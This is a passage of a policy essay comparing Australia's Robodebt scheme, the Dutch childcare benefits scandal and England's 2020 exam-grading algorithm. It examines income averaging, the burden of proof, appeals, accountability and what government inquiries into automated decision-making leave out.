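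Suppose a student works full time for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then studies for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. To simplify the rules, say she can earn A$150 a fortnight freely and then loses 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar. Her averaged income is

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight,

which would entitle her to only

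500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$75 a fortnight.

The software calculates that she was overpaid A$425 in each of 13 fortnights and assigns her a debt of A$5,525. She owes nothing, because she reported every fortnight correctly.

Income averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the data for the royal commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially badly affected because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

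The student could get the debt cancelled by proving when she had earned the money. But the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so she might need payslips from a café that had since closed. Before Robodebt, officials usually looked into such mismatches themselves, for instance by asking the employer.

According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the social services minister, Scott Morrison, proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the law. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, and recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done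 that".

Robodebt ended in November 2019. By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission into the scheme heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

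The commission was more willing than the Dutch committees to blame individuals. Its July 2023 report found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he rejected. It also criticised the Ombudsman's office and the information commissioner's office, according to a law blog's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that a sealed chapter referred some people for possible civil or criminal action, and that one of the 57 recommendations was for a body with power to monitor automated decisions. The government had already agreed to refund the debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

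### Where control failed

| | Netherlands | England | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | A small mistake could cost a parent the whole benefit | The school's past results limited its grades | An average stood in for each fortnight's income |
| The data | Citizenship, and past verdicts on other families | Earlier students' results | One annual figure |
| The burden of proof | Parents had to prove entitlement without knowing what was missing | Students had no exam in which to prove themselves | People had to find old payslips |
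| Appeal | Courts long accepted the harsh rule | No settled route for challenging a grade on its merits | Tribunals cancelled single debts, but the scheme went on |
| Staff | Caseworkers could call someone a fraudster but couldn't see why the model had picked her | In larger classes, teachers could rank students but not set their grades | Staff no longer had to check a debt with the employer first |

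Human review did not prevent the Dutch scandal. A caseworker reviewed every application that the model selected and had real authority over the outcome. This involvement might even have satisfied a court that the decision wasn't solely automated. But some officials distrusted the families they were checking, and one described families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a financial incentive to find fraud even where there was none.

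The burden of proof determines the outcome when evidence is missing. Suppose an agency sends out 1,000 debt notices and 400 of the people owe nothing. If they have to disprove the debt and 60% succeed, the other 160 will pay money they don't owe. If the agency has to prove each debt, those 160 will pay nothing, though some people who do owe money will avoid paying. The software's error rate is the same in both cases. A government may reasonably accept some risk of wrongly charging people, but it should make that choice openly. It also makes sense to put the burden on whoever can get the evidence more easily, which is usually an agency with legal powers to question employers rather than the person who received the notice.

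Appeals can also correct individual mistakes without changing the rule that produced them. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but first-tier rulings were not public and settled only the case at hand, so the department could cancel one person's debt and go on sending the same notice to thousands of others. For appeals to give people control over a system, someone has to count the successful ones, look for a common cause and have the power to stop the system. Likewise, if 20 applicants rejected by the hiring firm ask for a review and 15 of them were rejected because the tool misread a date, the firm needs to fix the tool as well as reconsider those 15.

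The problem was different in England, where students could not sensibly challenge their grades because nobody had settled what would count as evidence. Two days before the results, the education secretary promised that students could appeal using marks from mock exams. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

The Dutch compensation scheme offers some evidence that a fuller hearing makes a difference. Officials first checked each parent's claim quickly, then did a longer assessment with more information and more time for the parent's own account. They recognised about 14,740 parents as victims only after the longer assessment, according to Palmen. That is roughly a third of all recognised victims. We can't tell how much of the difference came from listening to parents and how much from looking further into the records.

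The government has also partly reversed the burden of proof. According to a letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), two routes for claiming additional losses largely rest on the presumption that the wrongful demands caused a family's later troubles. Parents who want a more exact calculation have to make the connection plausible themselves, and will probably get less. Some families must be getting more than they lost under the presumption. After what had happened, the government seems right to prefer overpaying to underpaying, especially since the committee assessing actual losses can deal with only about 900 people a year and has around 9,000 waiting.

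### Inseparable from people, or just badly run?

Supporters of the inseparability argument, that nobody can properly judge an AI system apart from the people around it, could cite all three cases. Testing Robodebt's code would have shown that it divided correctly. Testing the Dutch model could have revealed the citizenship indicator, but not that an official refused to tell a mother which document was missing. Australian officials had been matching tax records with benefit records long before 2015. The data hardly changed, but the matching did far more damage once officials stopped investigating mismatches themselves.

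That is good support for the modest claim that harm depends on how people use a system. The stronger claim, that AI cannot be separated from those people, is less well supported. Whiteford could see from the method alone that averaging was wrong. It would give the student with uneven earnings a false debt in any country and under any manager. Likewise, the data protection authority found the citizenship indicator by reading the model's scorecards. In both cases a narrow technical inspection could have exposed a serious fault years earlier, and it would have been a mistake to delay it until someone had studied the whole system.

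Poor management could explain why Dutch parents' questions went unanswered and why tribunal rulings changed nothing. It does not explain the English grades well, because Ofqual ran its formula much as it had intended, and better administration would have produced the same grades. The fault lay in what the minister asked for and in the decision to use earlier students' results to achieve it. For Robodebt, good management would have meant getting proper evidence for every debt, so officials would not have relied on averaging at all.

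The cases also show that knowing many people took part does little to settle who is responsible. The Dutch inquiry blamed the cabinet, parliament, agencies and courts, and said that journalists had helped to drive the tough policy. This may well be accurate, but it leaves a parent with no particular person to hold to account. The prime minister who resigned in January 2021 also led the next government. Computable reports that the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million, but it fined the minister as head of the tax authority, so the fine was paid with public money.

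In Australia, lawyers saw the legal problem in 2014, but other people decided to go ahead. Tracing requires someone who both understands a system's effects and accepts responsibility for them, and the government had split the understanding and the responsibility between different people. It could have closed that gap fairly easily by requiring the minister to sign a statement that he had read the legal advice.

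### What inquiries into failures leave out

Governments set up inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so inquiries can't show how often automated systems fail. Popescu Ljungholm (2026), in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, makes a similar point about two other well-known cases, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud and a British tool for sorting visa applications. Lawsuits and investigations left good records of both, but most systems have no comparable records.

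When inquiries examine only systems that caused harm, it is risky to infer causes from what those systems have in common. Imagine that governments run 1,000 automated systems, 25 of them cause a scandal, and inquiries find that 20 of the 25 had no working appeal. If 800 of the 1,000 systems had no working appeal, the scandal rate is 2.5% both without one (20 in 800) and with one (5 in 200), so the finding is not evidence that a missing appeal leads to scandal. Calculating these rates requires data on the other 975 systems, which the inquiries did not examine.

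The evidence in these three cases is stronger than that, because investigators could trace how the lack of an appeal left particular people stuck with wrong decisions. But the cases can't show how much appeals would reduce failures in general. Warnings are similarly hard to judge, because the memo that predicted a disaster is easy to find afterward, but officials also receive many warnings about projects that turn out fine. The legal advice on Robodebt still deserved attention, because it concerned whether the scheme was lawful, which someone could have checked before it began.

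Inquiries also miss harm that nobody notices. The English grades lasted only four days, partly because students all got their results on the same morning and could compare them. Dutch parents received their letters separately over several years, and many must have thought they were the only ones. Rejected job applicants are even more isolated. They usually don't know that software scored them, and each loses one chance of an interview instead of receiving a bill for €9,600. A hiring tool could wrongly reject thousands of people without causing a scandal, so the lack of an inquiry into a tool is weak evidence that it works.

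Publicized failures may also make officials too cautious. In *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, the UK's statistics regulator worried that public bodies had become less willing to use models for fear of a backlash. Avoiding models would not remove the risk of unfair decisions, since teachers' predictions were also biased and Dutch caseworkers mistreated families that no model had selected. A government would learn more by examining a random sample of its systems, including some that nobody had complained about, and checking a few hundred decisions from each.
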